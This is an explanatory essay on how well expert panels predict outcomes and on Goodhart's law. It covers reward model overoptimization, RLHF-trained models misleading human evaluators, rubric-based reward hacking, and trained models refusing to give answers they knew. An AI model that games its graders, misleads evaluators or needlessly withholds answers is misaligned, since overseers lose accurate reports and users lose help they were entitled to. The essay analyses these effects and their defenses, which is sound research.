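Researchers have compared expert verdicts on conference papers, research grants, business plans, research ideas and pianists with later outcomes, such as citations and profits. These outcomes are imperfect measures of quality, so a weak correlation can mean that the judges were wrong, that the measure was poor, or that luck decided the outcome.

### Seven years of citations

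The two NeurIPS committees of 2014 disagreed about a quarter of the papers they both reviewed, which left open whether either had chosen well. Seven years later, Cortes and Lawrence counted the citations of papers from the whole conference. They used the logarithm of the count so that a few famous papers wouldn't dominate the result. On this scale, a rise from 9 citations to 99 counts as much as a rise from 99 to 999.

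Among the 414 accepted papers, the reviewers' average score correlated with citations at 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. The conference had rejected 1,264 papers, and Cortes and Lawrence traced 680 of them, most of which had appeared elsewhere. Among the traced papers, the correlation was 0.22. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Cortes and Lawrence take the difference between the two correlations as evidence that reviewers identify weak papers better than strong ones.

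Part of that contrast is arithmetic. The conference accepted papers largely for their scores, so accepted papers have similar scores. That shrinks the correlation with citations, just as agreement between judges falls when a competition attracts only decent entries. Statisticians call this range restriction. Suppose a panel's marks for a large pile of essays correlate at 0.50 with the writers' later grades. Someone who checks only the quarter of the essays with the highest marks will find a correlation of about 0.27, even though the panel marked no worse. If the standard deviation of the scores among the selected items is *u* times what it is among all items, a correlation of *r* becomes

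r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

For the top quarter of a bell-shaped distribution, *u* is 0.49. For the remaining three-quarters it is about 0.73, so the rejected papers' range was also restricted, but less severely.

If scores alone decided acceptance and had the same straight-line relation to citations throughout, a correlation of 0.22 among rejected papers implies about 0.29 among all submissions and 0.15 among accepted papers. Range restriction would then explain about two-fifths of the drop from 0.22 to 0.05. The remaining gap, between 0.15 and 0.05, is a little under two standard errors, so it may reflect a real weakness in judging strong papers or it may be chance. If many of the 584 untraced papers were poor ones that their authors abandoned, reviewers were better at spotting weak work than the 0.22 suggests.

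Citations are also a doubtful measure of what the reviewers were judging. They don't reflect a paper's use in industry or public policy, and a sound paper in a small field will usually get fewer than a mediocre one in a crowded field. Reviewers' answers to a separate question about whether a paper could have a major impact correlated with accepted papers' citations at 0.16. The best predictor was reviewers' confidence in their own reviews, with a correlation of 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clearly written papers make reviewers confident and also attract citations. Reviewers may also feel most confident in crowded fields, where every paper has more potential readers.

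The correlation reported for a more recent dataset is a poor reason to think that reviewers judge rejected papers much better than this. *ReviewGuard* (Rasool, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.49 between reviewers' ratings and citations for the 1,000 most-cited of 2,365 papers that leading AI conferences had rejected and other venues later published. But the hundred most-cited of these 1,000, with 214 citations on average, had an average rating of 5.3, and the hundred least-cited, with 6 citations on average, had an average rating of 5.1. If ratings typically varied by about a point from paper to paper, averages this close imply a correlation nearer 0.05.

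### Authors as judges of their own papers

Authors know their papers better than any reviewer does, but they have a reason to praise them. In *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, Su, Collina and colleagues (2025) therefore asked authors with several submissions to the 2023 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) to rank their own papers, since nobody can rank all of their papers first. Just after the submission deadline, 1,342 authors ranked 2,592 papers. The rankings had no influence on the conference's decisions. Su and colleagues collected 16 months of citations for 1,527 of the papers.

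The researchers then compared average citations for authors' highest- and lowest-ranked papers, first using the authors' own rankings and then the reviewers' final scores.

| | Accepted, highest | Accepted, lowest | Rejected, highest | Rejected, lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors' ranking | 27.4 | 13.8 | 12.4 | 6.4 |
| Reviewers' scores | 25.6 | 17.6 | 10.0 | 9.2 |

Papers that authors ranked first had about twice as many citations as those they ranked last. The differences in citations by reviewer score were not statistically significant.

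Among accepted papers, however, the authors' advantage depends heavily on one paper with 979 citations. Its authors ranked it first among their submissions, but reviewers scored it lowest. Each average covers 280 authors, so this paper adds at least 3.5 citations to the authors' "highest" average and to the reviewers' "lowest" average. If it counted once in each, removing it leaves a gap between highest and lowest of about 10 citations for the authors' rankings and 11 for the reviewers' scores.

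Range restriction also puts the reviewers at a disadvantage here, because their scores helped decide which papers were accepted and the authors' rankings did not. The reviewers' scores therefore vary less within the accepted and rejected groups than across all papers.

The result for rejected papers is firmer because it does not depend on any single paper. The reviewers' scores barely distinguished the more cited papers from the less cited ones. Authors may know which of their rejected papers has an idea worth pursuing, even if the experiments are unfinished.

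But authors can also influence the outcome they are predicting. An author will probably give more talks about the paper she thinks is her best and build on it in later work. Su and colleagues found the same pattern after excluding self-citations. They also point out that the favorites were already ahead in the first two months after the conference opened, too soon for publicity there to have led to new papers. But more than half of the papers had been online since before the reviews came back, so authors had already had months to promote their favorites.

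### Two readings of the same grants

In 2015 the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha published a study of 137,215 research grants that the NIH had funded between 1980 and 2008. Committees of scientists had given each application a percentile score, with 0 as the best. Li and Agha looked only at funded grants because funding itself helps researchers publish, however accurate the committee's judgment was.

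A score about 10 points worse, or one standard deviation, was associated with 19% fewer citations to the papers that came out of the grant. To test whether committees were simply favoring famous scientists, whose papers attract citations anyway, Li and Agha compared applications from the same year and committee, and adjusted for each applicant's publications, earlier grants, career stage and institution. With these adjustments, the same difference in score was associated with 15% fewer citations, 14% fewer patents, and 22% fewer papers among the most-cited 0.1% of their year. The committees had apparently learned something from the proposals that they could not have learned from the applicants' CVs.

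A year later, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalyzed the same data in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* and reached a much bleaker conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants with a score of 20 or better, because the NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Within that range, scores accounted for about 1% of the variance in citations. When a random grant from the more-cited half is paired with one from the less-cited half, the more-cited grant has the better score 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Only grants with a score of 2 or better stood out from the rest, and even among those with a perfect 0, 17% produced no citations.

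The narrower range explains some of the difference between the two studies, but the main reason is that predicting one grant's outcome is much harder than comparing averages over many. In the data that Fang and colleagues used, each extra point on the score goes with 9.6 fewer citations. Ten points therefore go with 96 fewer, a third of the average of 291 in Li and Agha's full sample. But a typical grant's citations differ from the prediction by about 600, so luck can easily hide a difference of 96 between two grants. With a thousand grants at each score, the luck mostly cancels, leaving an uncertainty of about 19 citations in each average, and the difference is clear. An agency that funds thousands of projects therefore has good reason to prefer scores of 5 to scores of 15, even though a scientist with a 15 has little reason to think her project is worse than a colleague's with a 5.

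Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers could identify the top 20% of applications and let a lottery choose among them. But by their own figures, if the agency can fund half of that group, choosing the better-scored half would improve the average score by 5 points compared with a lottery, which corresponds to about 48 more citations per grant. That gain is not negligible, though it may not justify the reviewers' time.

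Some of those 48 citations may not reflect good judgment. Citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004, while competition for money grew and funded grants came to have better scores. Newer grants would therefore have had better scores and more citations even if the committees could not judge quality. Li and Agha guard against this by comparing grants from the same year, but Fang and colleagues could not adjust for the year. They also note that the NIH often cuts the budgets of grants it funds despite poor scores, which could itself reduce a project's output.

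Neither study shows how the rejected applications would have turned out. Correcting for range restriction doesn't help much here, because it assumes the straight-line relationship between scores and citations continues among the rejected applications. If citations kept falling by 9.6 a point, the line would reach zero by about the 45th percentile, and applications beyond it would have a negative number of citations.

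### Business plans in Nigeria

Business plans have a more concrete criterion, which is whether the firm is operating three years later. In 2011 the Nigerian government's YouWiN! competition attracted 23,844 young applicants. After an initial screening, 6,000 of them were invited to a training course, and 4,517 then submitted full business plans averaging 13,000 words. Twenty judges with experience of Nigerian business scored the plans on ten criteria without knowing who had written them. About 1,200 applicants won grants averaging nearly $50,000.

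In *Predicting Entrepreneurial Success is Hard*, McKenzie and Sansone followed about 2,500 of the applicants and recorded business ownership three years later for 2,128 of them. They analyzed winners and losers separately because the grants helped firms survive. About 94% of winners were in business, compared with 58% of losers.

Among applicants who did not win, higher scores were not significantly associated with being in business or with a firm's number of employees, sales or profits. All four associations were slightly negative. Among winners, those with higher scores had more employees, but scores explained only about 2% of the variation in employee numbers. Higher-scoring winners also received larger grants, and the association was no longer significant once McKenzie and Sansone accounted for grant size.

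Almost nothing predicted success well, so the judges were not missing something obvious. McKenzie and Sansone gave machine learning programs 566 facts about each applicant, and the programs were right 60% to 66% of the time about whether a non-winner would be in business. Always guessing "yes" would have been right 59% of the time, and the judges' scores did no better. But a 12-puzzle test of abstract reasoning reached 67%. Applicants took the test after the competition, so the judges could not have used the results, but it suggests that the judges learned less from spending 30 to 45 minutes on each plan than they would have learned from the test scores.

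One of the judges' ten marks, the one for "ability to manage", did better. It predicted all four outcomes among non-winners, even after a correction for the number of marks tested. It predicted none of them among winners, perhaps because nearly all winners stayed in business.

Range restriction is a less convincing explanation here. The initial screening had removed three-quarters of the applicants, but the remaining scores still ran from 2 to 91 out of 100. A better explanation is that only one judge seems to have marked each plan, and an average of several judges' marks might have predicted more. An independent team marked 204 of the plans again, and its average was within half a point of the original judges' average. The two groups were therefore equally strict overall, but they could still have disagreed about individual plans.

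The outcome measures are also imperfect. Owners reported their own sales and profits, and the organizers had asked for plans that were innovative, feasible and likely to create jobs, which is not quite the same as profitable. In a smaller competition in Ghana, Marcel Fafchamps and Christopher Woodruff found that judges' scores did have some predictive power. Those firms were nine years old on average, so the judges could consider their past performance, whereas most of the Nigerian applicants were starting new businesses.

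### Research ideas before and after the work

Reviewers usually score a research idea before anyone knows whether it works. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested such scores by having people carry out the ideas. In their earlier study, experts had scored ideas for research on language models and preferred those from an AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet to those from human researchers. For the new study, 43 researchers each received a random idea within a topic they knew, spent an average of 103 hours on it, and wrote a short paper about the results. Then 58 reviewers scored the papers without knowing which ideas had come from the AI.

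| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the AI's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The AI's ideas lost their lead and ended up slightly behind, but with 19 human projects and 24 AI projects, the final difference could be due to chance. Within each group, an idea's score before the work was mostly a weak predictor of its score afterward. For the AI's ideas, excitement scores before and after the work were negatively correlated.

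The first reviewers had often assumed that the method would work. One called an idea's prospects "pretty hard to predict", then said it would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded. The later reviewers could see whether the experiments had succeeded, and they also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs, which almost nobody had mentioned when reviewing the proposals. Assuming that a method will work helps an exciting idea more than a modest one, and the AI's ideas may have sounded more exciting. The AI's ideas also tended to include studies with human participants, which six of the researchers replaced with automatic scoring to save money, but leaving out those six projects did not change the result.

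The weakness of this study is that its later measure is also an expert verdict. The second group of reviewers came from much the same population as the first, so any taste the two groups shared would have shifted an idea's score the same way both times. The second group's effectiveness scores come closest to an independent measure of quality, because reviewers could check them against experimental results. Even those scores depend on how well researchers carried out each idea. The researchers spent an average of 113 hours on each human idea and 94 on each AI idea, although reviewers rated the code for both as equal in quality. The AI ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, so the scores are better evidence about reviewers than about what AI can propose today.

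### When the verdict causes the outcome

Pianists who do well in the Queen Elisabeth competition in Brussels tend to have more successful careers. This may be because the jury recognized the best pianists, or because concert promoters hired the pianists it ranked highest. If promoters hired by rank because they trusted the jury, its rankings would seem to predict careers even if it had drawn them by lot.

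The competition's random playing order helps to separate the two explanations. Finalists play over six successive nights, two each night, in an order drawn by lot. Flôres and Ginsburgh (1996), in *The Queen Elisabeth Musical Competition*, examined whether this order affects the final ranking. Herbert Glejser and Bruno Heyndels reported in 2001 that finalists rank higher when they play later in the week, and when they play second rather than first on a given night. This is already evidence against the jury, because a random draw doesn't affect how good the pianists are.

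In *Expert opinion and compensation*, Ginsburgh and van Ours used the draw for playing order to measure how much a high rank helps a pianist's later career. Economists call the draw an instrumental variable because it changes the ranking but has nothing to do with ability. Suppose pianists who play on the last night finish, on average, three places higher than those who play on the first and later give 30 more concerts. The two groups are equally talented on average, so the higher rank must account for the extra concerts, at ten per place. The actual study covered eleven competitions, and an earlier version, *Does it Pay to do Well in Competitions?* (2001), reports that high scores improve later success.

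This reasoning fails if the playing order affects careers other than through the jury's ranking. For example, if more promoters attend on the last night, a pianist who plays then might be hired by someone who never looks at the ranking. The estimate would then overstate how much the ranking affected her career.

A high rank itself helps a career, so the raw correlation between rank and success exaggerates how well the jury judged. The same problem can arise wherever people act on a verdict. For this reason, Li and Agha left out rejected applications, and McKenzie and Sansone analyzed winners separately and adjusted for grant size. Those adjustments may be incomplete if, for example, a high score also raises an applicant's confidence or reputation.

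Asmat, Borowiecki and Law studied 370 editions of international music competitions and found that the jury and the audience agreed almost 40% of the time, ranging from 27% in piano competitions to 75% in conducting. Musicians who won an audience prize were more likely to win later competitions, while the jury's first choices were not. This may not mean the juries chose badly, because a musician who has won first prize may have less reason to enter another competition. Juries also chose most of the later winners, so this criterion is not independent of expert opinion either.

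### Weak work and strong work

The follow-up studies give less support than one might expect to the common claim that panels can weed out bad work even if they can't rank good work. Fang and colleagues describe the claim as generally agreed about grant applications.

The 2014 NeurIPS papers are the best evidence that expert scores predict outcomes better among weak submissions than among strong ones, although range restriction and chance could together explain the difference between accepted and rejected papers. ICML 2023 showed the opposite pattern. The citation gap between higher- and lower-scored papers was 8 among accepted papers and less than 1 among rejected ones, though neither gap was statistically significant. Among funded NIH grants, Li and Agha found that scores were most informative at the very top of the range, and they found no sign that better scores went with fewer papers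 in the bottom fifth by citations. McKenzie and Sansone looked for a link between scores and success among low-scoring business plans in Nigeria and found none.

These comparisons mostly leave out the worst work, however. NIH committees rejected 40% to 50% of applications without discussing them, and nobody followed those up. The Nigerian screening had removed most applicants before the judges read any plans. A committee may be excellent at recognizing a proposal with no control group or a business with no customers, but a study of funded projects can't show this because it excludes the ones the committee rejected.

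Disagreement between judges is not the main reason that their scores predict so little. The two NeurIPS committees' average scores correlated at 0.55, so the scores could have correlated with some outcome at up to √0.55, or 0.74. Their estimated correlation with citations, across all submissions, was only 0.29. Much of what the reviewers agreed on was therefore unrelated to citations. It may have been quality that citations don't measure, or a shared error, and we can't tell which from citation counts.

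To learn whether its reviewers can recognize bad proposals, an agency would have to fund a few of the proposals they rejected, chosen at random, and follow them for as long as the ones they approved.

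## What happens when work is made or selected to win approval

A panel that judged this year's essays well may do worse next year, even if the judges and their standards stay the same, because applicants will have learned what it likes.

### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

In the 1970s the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that statistical patterns tend to break down "once pressure is placed upon" them in order to control something. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) quote his original wording in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. A broader paraphrase is better known: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

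*Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) credits the psychologist Donald Campbell with noticing the problem first. Campbell's law holds that the more people rely on a number to make social decisions, the more they will corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it is supposed to monitor. The essay *Goodhart's and Campbell's Law are different* separates this from Goodhart's law, which is about the measure and would apply if the panel's marks stopped distinguishing good essays from bad ones. Campbell's law is about the people under pressure, and would apply if schools stopped teaching any kind of writing that the panel doesn't reward.

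### The best of a thousand essays

Suppose the foundation receives 1,000 essays and its panel is so large that the judges' individual errors average out. An essay's score is then its quality plus the bias all the judges share, such as a liking for neat handwriting. Suppose also that quality and bias are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Scores then have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41.

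The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning essay should score about 3.24 × 1.41, or 4.58. Quality accounts for half of the variance in scores, so on average it accounts for half of the winner's lead, or 2.29. The other 2.29 is bias. If the foundation could see quality directly, it would choose an essay with a quality of 3.24.

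Suppose that entrants learn to exploit the bias, some much better than others, so that its standard deviation doubles and its variance rises to 4. Scores then have a variance of 5, and the winning score rises to 3.24 × √5, or about 7.2. But quality now accounts for only a fifth of the variance, so the winner's quality falls to about 1.45, which is lower than last year's winner's, even though its score is the highest the foundation has ever given.

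Adding more judges would help very little. The table shows the winner's expected quality when each judge, like the nine teachers who favored neat handwriting, also makes private errors with a variance of 2.

| Number of judges | Before entrants exploit the bias | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.62 | 1.23 |
| 9 | 2.17 | 1.42 |
| Unlimited | 2.29 | 1.45 |

Adding judges reduces the errors particular to each judge but not the bias they all share. Once entrants have learned that bias, a foundation that replaced its nine judges with nine thousand would gain 0.03.

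These results assume that some entrants exploit the bias more than others. If coaching added the same amount to every score, the ranking would not change and the winner would be as good as before. The example also assumes that coaching doesn't affect quality. If it improved every essay by 0.84, the winner would be as good as last year's, but if it took time away from learning to write, the winner's quality would be below 1.45. A bias that partly follows quality does less harm. With a correlation of 0.5 between bias and quality, the winner's quality would be 2.81 before anyone exploited the bias. The normal distribution also makes extreme values rare. If a few entrants could gain enormously from the bias, they would take the top places almost regardless of how well they wrote.

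Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove a more general limit for errors whose extremes are no more common than a normal distribution's. If the error in the panel's average has a variance of *v* and there are *K* entries, the winner's score exceeds its quality on average by at most

√(2v ln K)

For the first 1,000 essays, the limit is 3.72 and the actual excess is 2.29. Increasing the number of entries from a thousand to a million raises the limit by only 41%, while doubling the standard deviation of the shared bias doubles the limit. A foundation should therefore worry more about entrants learning its judges' tastes than about getting more entries.

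Afrin and Shihab also prove in general what the nine teachers illustrated, that judges' scores alone can't reveal how large their shared bias is.

Selection can inflate a score even if nobody exploits anything. On the website Chatbot Arena, people compare two AI models' answers and vote for the better one. Companies could privately test several versions of a model there and publish only the one that did best. In simulations, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that the best expected score rose as a company tested more versions, up to 50. Suppose ten versions are equally good, and luck moves each score by a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest-scoring version will appear about 15 points better than it is. New votes on the published version would correct that error, because its luck would not carry over, but they would not correct a bias that most voters share.

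### Over-optimizing a learned reward

AI developers deliberately train models to win approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. They then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgments were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so they let a large reward model stand in for people and called its scores the "gold" reward. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences and optimized against those, either by choosing the highest-scoring of *n* answers or by reinforcement learning. The gold reward rose at first and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept climbing.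 When they chose the best of *n* answers, the gold reward followed the curve

R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here *d* measures how far selection has moved the answers from what the original model typically writes, and α and β depend on the reward model. The gold reward peaks at *d* = α/(2β), and the improvement is gone by *d* = α/β. Gao and colleagues chose this curve using up to 1,000 answers per question, then tested it successfully with 60,000.

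In the essay example, the winner's quality always rises with its score as long as the bias stays the same. Gao and colleagues derive the same result for independent noise, so such noise can't explain why the gold reward fell. They suggest that a feature such as length may be a good sign of quality among ordinary answers but not among extreme ones. A reward model trained only on ordinary answers will still reward length in extreme ones.

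The decline was less severe when reward models had more parameters or more training data. The study's weakness is that the gold reward also came from a model, so the experiment doesn't include the errors people make. But *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes a similar rise and fall in methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model.

### Persuading human evaluators

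In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, two tasks with known right answers. They then gave 35 experienced readers three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students with programming experience ten minutes to judge each program. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one built for that task and one built from Chatbot Arena votes.

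| | Rise in approval, in points | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. After training, the models' arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and their invented evidence was more convincing. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and ran slightly more tests, but still made more mistakes.

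But there are good reasons to doubt this result. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original study's code and found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected and reran one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims.

The experiment's design also partly explains the programming result. Wen and colleagues gave a program full reward if it passed the two easiest tests, because they had found that evaluators usually tried only a few simple tests. Training therefore encouraged programs that pass the kind of test the evaluators then used to check them. This is a plausible example of what happens when a reward is based on the judges' shortcuts, but it is weak evidence that ordinary training makes models more misleading.

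Other human evaluations have no right answers to check against. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025), two of the researchers compared a model's responses with reference responses on 200 examples. One preferred the model's response 70.0% of the time and the other 71.5%, while an LLM judge preferred it 68.5% of the time. The LLM judge was evidently a fair substitute for the two researchers, but all three could have preferred responses that merely looked better.

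### Checklists and the judges who apply them

Many developers now train models on medical advice and other open-ended tasks using a rubric, a checklist written for each question. An LLM judge checks the response against each item, and the reward is the weighted share of items satisfied.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model with either a weak or a strong LLM judge and checked its responses with a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. When the model trained with the weak judge, the panel unanimously rejected a growing share of the medical credits it newly earned, which rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

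The strong judge did not solve the problem. The three panel members preferred the trained model's medical responses to the original model's on 85.8% of questions when they used the checklist, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they judged without it. On seven-point scales, the trained model had gained about 1.1 points for completeness but lost 0.9 for factual correctness and 2.9 for conciseness. About 90% of the checklists' weight rewarded a response for containing something, and very little penalized it for being wrong or too long.

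*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar reversal with a different set of medical criteria. Training raised a small model's checklist score from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate criteria that doctors had written and the training had not used. The trained model's answer to a parent whose baby had a fever ran to more than 10,000 characters and still failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case. Cutting the answers by 42% did not change the score on the doctors' criteria, so length was not the main cause. The paper attributes the drop to adding up the checklist items, because a correct decision about whether someone needs urgent care can earn no more than a reminder to drink water, which is much easier to include.

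An LLM applied the doctors' criteria, so the study doesn't show that doctors would have rejected the answers. LLM judges can also disagree sharply about which model is better. On science questions, without a checklist, one judge preferred the original model in 1% of comparisons and another preferred it in 90%.

### Panels with the same blind spot

Using several judges instead of one does not necessarily stop a model from learning to exploit them. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) tested this on school mathematics problems, whose answers anyone can check. A group of evaluator models gave a steadier reward than one evaluator, and accuracy improved at first. With longer training, the group's reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell.

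In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) traced the damage to a particular error that several judges shared. They trained two models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". When they set their LLM judges to accept only answers they rated very likely to be correct, the judges rejected many correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. Only twelve of the training questions that the models answered correctly were about such capitals, and a majority vote of five judges rejected ten or eleven of those answers. After training, the two models refused to name 85% and 95% of the other former-state capitals they had known.

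Strictness alone caused some of this. Yue and Vance also graded answers with an answer key and rejected some at random, so that the models said "I don't know" equally often. The models then refused to name 19% and 50% of the capitals. The rest came from the judges' shared doubt, which did not show up in overall accuracy or the overall refusal rate. The models still knew most of the capitals, since they gave them correctly when the researchers blocked the words "I don't know".

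Training also exaggerated the judges' bias. One model refused between 62% and 95% of the former-state capitals that its own judge would have accepted. A panel's slight, uneven doubts can therefore become almost a rule in work made to win its approval. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) recommends testing whether a trick that works on one judge also works on the others, because agreement among the judges would not reveal this.

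### When approval and quality rise together

Work made to win approval often improves, at least for a while. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) graded a model throughout its medical training with both the judge that supplied the reward and a stronger judge from another company. Both scores rose for about 240 steps, so someone who stopped there would have concluded that the training worked. After that, the stronger judge's score fell from its peak of 31%, while the reward judge's score kept rising to 72%.

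In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), machine learning researchers confirmed the improvement. They preferred the trained model's research plans to the original model's in 70% of comparisons, and gave the trained model's plans an average score of 7.89 out of 10, compared with 7.31 for the original's. These researchers had not supplied the training reward, so the model had not simply learned to please them. But nobody carried out the plans, and in the experiment by Si, Hashimoto and Yang, scores for research ideas were mostly a weak guide to the finished projects' scores.

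Training also appeared to improve writing in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, where two LLM judges without a checklist preferred the trained model's writing almost every time. The writing may really have improved, or these judges may share a taste in prose with the judge used to train the model. In medicine, the doctors' criteria provided a partial check on the judges' tastes, but writing has no equivalent.

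### Wine made for one critic

Robert Parker, an American critic who scored wines out of 100, could quickly change a winery's fortunes. Many people in the wine trade believe that producers responded by making the rich, concentrated wines he was thought to like, a trend they call "Parkerization".

Adam Tolmach, who had made wine in California for 25 years, got good scores when he tried to please the critic Robert Parker's palate, but felt his wines had "lost their rudder", according to Decanter's *I won't drink my own Parker-rated wines, says California winemaker*. The trade magazine SevenFifty Daily reports that the dominant style on California's Central Coast also came to match the critics' prevailing taste.

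Robert Parker Wine Advocate's *The Big Parkerization Lie* calls such accounts of Parker's career baseless, though the publication has an obvious interest in the matter.

Tolmach's admission is good evidence that at least one producer adapted, since he had little to gain by criticizing his own wine, but it doesn't show how common this was. The Central Coast's style could also have changed because drinkers already wanted richer wines and Parker happened to share their taste. A better test would compare wineries that depended on his scores with neighbors that sold most of their wine directly to visitors. If only the first group changed its style as his influence grew, demand and weather would be poor explanations.

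Tolmach preferred his earlier style, but that does not show that the wines got worse, because other drinkers may have agreed with Parker. Rising scores would not show whether quality had changed either, because the critic might have become more generous, the wines might have improved, or producers might have learned what he liked.

### Defenses and their costs

Replacing the judges can work if the new ones have different biases. In the essay example, a new panel with an unrelated bias that no entrant has studied would raise the winner's quality from 1.45 back to 2.29. Averaging the two panels' scores would raise it only to 2.16. The benefit lasts until entrants learn the new panel's tastes, so the foundation has to keep finding qualified judges who don't share the old ones.

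New judges also bring little benefit if they apply the same flawed criteria, as Mahmoud and colleagues' panel did. Their strong judge roughly halved the loss in overall quality on medical questions but cost much more to run than the weak one. Gao and colleagues suggest periodically collecting new human feedback and retraining the reward model. By their formula, each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount to the final gold reward, so each extra round adds less than the one before without costing less.

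A foundation could also hide from entrants which criteria will count. Yang and colleagues tried a version of this by randomly dropping 30% or 50% of the checklist at each training step. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak when training used the full checklist, and 16.4 points when half was dropped. This required no extra judging and barely affected the reward on the training task. But it only slowed the decline, since a trick that satisfies most of the criteria still works when half of them are missing. In an essay competition, hidden criteria would also make it harder for honest entrants to know what the foundation wants.

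Better criteria can delay the problem too. In *Chasing the Tail* (2025), developers repeatedly revised checklists by comparing strong and varied responses, and the trained models kept their gains for much longer. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* kept the criteria but grouped them, and gave a response credit for a group only if it met every criterion in that group. This raised the score on the doctors' criteria from 26.0 to 36.8, still well below the original model's 54.1.

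Limiting selection is easy, but it gives up some quality. If the foundation accepted only 100 essays instead of 1,000, the winner's expected quality would fall from 2.29 to 1.77, or from 1.45 to 1.12 once entrants had learned the bias. Less selection improves quality only where higher scores have begun to go with lower quality, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments. A developer then has to know when to stop, and can't tell from the training score. The training score from Mahmoud and colleagues' weak judge was highest at or near the end of training, long after the panel's score had peaked. They did find a more easily obtained signal, which was how much more likely the model was to write its checklist-guided answers when it could see the checklist. This difference was smallest within 100 training steps of the panel's peak.

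Checking a few top-scoring entries thoroughly is usually better value. Suppose the foundation takes the ten highest-scoring essays after entrants have learned the bias, finds out how good each one is, and gives the prize to the best. The winner's expected quality rises from 1.45 to about 2.6, which is higher than the panel achieved before anyone exploited its bias. The foundation needs only ten careful checks instead of a thousand. Developers can economize in the same way. Yang and colleagues used their stronger judge only once every 20 steps because it cost 20 times as much as the cheap one.

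The checks need a criterion, and not every quality has one. They can also be wrong. A faulty check, like a faulty answer key, can make judges appear to share errors. Afrin and Shihab show that two checks can solve this problem if their errors are unrelated to each other and to the judges' errors, and they recommend using checks of different kinds. For a program, these might be a set of tests and an engineer who reads the code, since the engineer is unlikely to repeat a mistake in the tests.

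## How panels' standards change over time

The meaning of a panel's marks can change even if no entrant tries to please the judges. Suppose the foundation trains new teachers to judge its essay contest by showing them last year's winning essays. The teachers learn what a good essay looks like, including that it is rather long. If each year's winners are 10% longer than the essays the panel used as models, the models will nearly double in length in seven years. The teachers may still agree closely every year because they all studied the same winners.

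A shift in all the judges' standards, like an error they share, doesn't show up in their agreement. If all five teachers start marking two points lower, the best essay still comes first, but fewer essays reach the pass mark of 14.

Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied a company whose reviewers scored recordings of an AI agent conducting job interviews. Two reviewers who scored the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations. When the stricter one joined, the average scores stopped rising, although the agent was improving. Zhang and Esposito could correct for this because the two reviewers' batches overlapped, but their correction assumes that each reviewer's strictness stayed constant. If both had become more lenient together, the scores would have looked just like those of an improving agent. Support tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative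 to tickets about technical issues, which is some outside evidence that the agent did improve.

### When clear cases become rare

In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed students 1,000 dots, one at a time, in shades from purple to blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. For some students the share of blue dots stayed the same. For the others it fell from half to 6%, and these students began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue.

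The effect persisted when Levari and colleagues warned participants that blue dots would definitely become rarer, when they told them to be consistent, and when they paid them for consistency. It also appeared when the number of blue dots fell suddenly. When blue dots became more common, participants called fewer dots blue.

The researchers found the same pattern with 800 computer-generated faces. As threatening faces became rarer, participants began to see neutral ones as threatening. In a task closer to the work of a panel, participants played members of an ethics board and decided whether to allow each of 240 proposed studies. As clearly unethical proposals became rarer, they rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

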